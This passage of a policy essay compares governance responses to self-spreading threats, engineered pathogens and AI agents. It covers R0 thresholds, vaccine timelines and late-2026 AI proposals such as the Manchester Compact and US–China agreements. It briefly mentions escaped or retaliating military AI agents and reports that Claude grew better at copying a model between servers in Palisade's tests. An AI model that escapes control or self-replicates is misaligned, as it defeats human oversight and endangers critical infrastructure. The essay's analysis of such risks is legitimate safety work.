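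For replicators, this would mean funding invention where it is most likely to succeed, helping poor countries with delivery and clean-up, and reserving strong enforcement for preventing catastrophic releases. This approach requires much less central power than Bostrom's remedy, but more than Buterin would like.

The weakness of such institutions is that they usually improve in response to failures. Governments wrote the current health regulations after SARS and amended them after COVID-19. If the first failure killed billions, there might be no chance to revise the rules. Barrett's method also assumes that each government's interests are known, but a government may see a replicator as a weapon. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect states to build AI agents that attack electricity, fuel and water systems.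 They think smaller powers may be especially drawn to agents that retaliate automatically if the government is cut off.

Dubber and Lazar propose remedies from both camps. They want governments to keep such agents away from rogue groups, which requires policing, and to study how to disable an escaped agent. They also want essential services to have backups that don't depend on computers. Letting staff run a water plant by hand protects it even from agents nobody has encountered yet, and this backup doesn't require any other government's cooperation.

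### Facts that would decide it

Buterin's case is strongest where ordinary protection can bring R below 1 without nearly everyone having it. The table shows the share of people who would need it, assuming they mix evenly. In the last column, people adopt three different measures independently of one another.

| R0 | One measure that blocks 90% of infections | Three measures that each block 50% |
|---|---|---|
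| 2 | 56% | 41% |
| 3 | 74% | 61% |
| 6 | 93% | 90% |
| 12 | Not enough at 100% | Not enough at 100% |

For a virus like early COVID-19, with an R0 of around 3, several mediocre measures with 61 percent uptake would stop an outbreak. Many countries could manage that if buildings provided clean air by default. At an R0 of 6, the measures would work only if few people refused or neglected them, and at 12 they would fail even with universal uptake. Those cases don't automatically prove Bostrom right, since protection that leaves R above 1 can still slow an outbreak and save lives, but defenders would have to rely more on preventing the virus's release.

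It also matters whether protection works against unknown threats. Developing a vaccine or a patch usually requires studying the threat first. Air filters work regardless of which virus is in the air, and walls between parts of a computer network can stop many kinds of intruder. A country is less vulnerable to a new threat when more of its protection is general in this way.

General protection can also give people time to develop a specific countermeasure. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, compared with 326 days for COVID-19. Suppose 1,000 people are infected at the start and precautions slow the spread so that infections double every 30 days. About 10,000 people would be infected by day 100, and about 1.9 million by day 326. If infections doubled every three days instead, as they did in many places in early 2020,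 the virus would spread through the world's population in under three months, before even the faster vaccine was ready.

The weakest places remain exposed until vaccines reach them, which can be long after authorization. It took more than a year after Britain's first Covid-19 vaccination for a tenth of people in low-income countries to get a dose. If general protection could keep R close to 1 for that long, Buterin's approach would be enough for most pandemics. If an engineered pathogen had an R0 of 12, killed most of the people it infected and could come from any of thousands of laboratories, Bostrom's argument would be hard to reject, even for people who object to his freedom tags.

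AI agents are harder to classify because nobody has measured their R on the real internet, and they can change tactics when a defense works. A patch can reach millions of machines overnight, which supports Buterin's view. But a published model can't be recalled, so developers have to exercise restraint before publishing it, and defenders have to be ready for whatever it can do.

### What the proposals of late 2026 contain

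Governments have begun to discuss shared rules for AI. Earlier agreements suggest checking whether each proposal helps weak countries, includes a way to verify promises, and puts countries that stay out at a disadvantage.

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. AI should do what people want and let them step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and be kept away from bad actors.

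In the announcement, Britain offers other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, but the announcement mentions no funding for poorer countries. The independent checks are a start on verification, but the announcement doesn't say who would appoint the experts or what would happen if a developer turned them away. It also mentions no penalty for a country that stays out.

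Even willing inspectors might be able to confirm only that a company had run its safety tests, not that its model was safe. The institute itself says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain also intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports, so it is asking others for commitments it has not yet put into a dedicated law.

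China and the United States have agreed to less, announcing a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue to follow in November after a September summit in Washington, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with no inspections. Still, a private channel could partly solve the old problem of governments hiding escaped agents, because telling one other government is less risky than telling the world.

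In November, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Outsiders would struggle to check compliance anyway, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

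| Proposal | Help for weak countries | Verification | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Expertise, no money named | Independent experts, powers not settled | None named |
| US–China incident channel | None | None named | None named |
| US–China agreement on military AI | None | Not explained | None named |
| Chesterman's AI agency | Shared benefits of AI | Modeled on the IAEA | Enforcement, mostly through states |

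The last row, included for comparison, is Chesterman's hypothetical agency from 2021, which would share the benefits of AI in return for limits on the most dangerous uses, such as uncontainable systems. He doesn't think scientists' own restraint would be enough. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to put off the riskiest gene-splicing experiments. The agreement held partly because nearly all of them worked for public institutions and most of the leading researchers could fit into one conference. AI developers are too scattered and competitive for a similar agreement to hold.

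World leaders at the UN in September also called for pacing AI development, coordinating between countries and building up weaker countries' capacity. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed this but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Of these, pacing most needs verification. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely 2026) explains why a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work and surveys ways for the two to check on each other. If only one of them held back, the other could still publish a dangerous model for everyone.

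The G20 is a reasonable place to seek that kind of restraint, because both countries belong to it, as do most others likely to publish a leading model soon. Its members could also penalize uncooperative countries by barring those countries' companies from selling AI services in their markets. The G20 is less suited to getting neglected machines cleaned, because Nigeria, where PlugX was most common, takes part only through the African Union and would get little help from an agreement that provided no money.

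Burnham has said that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The summit is almost a year away, and over nine months Claude became far better at copying a model from server to server in Palisade's tests.
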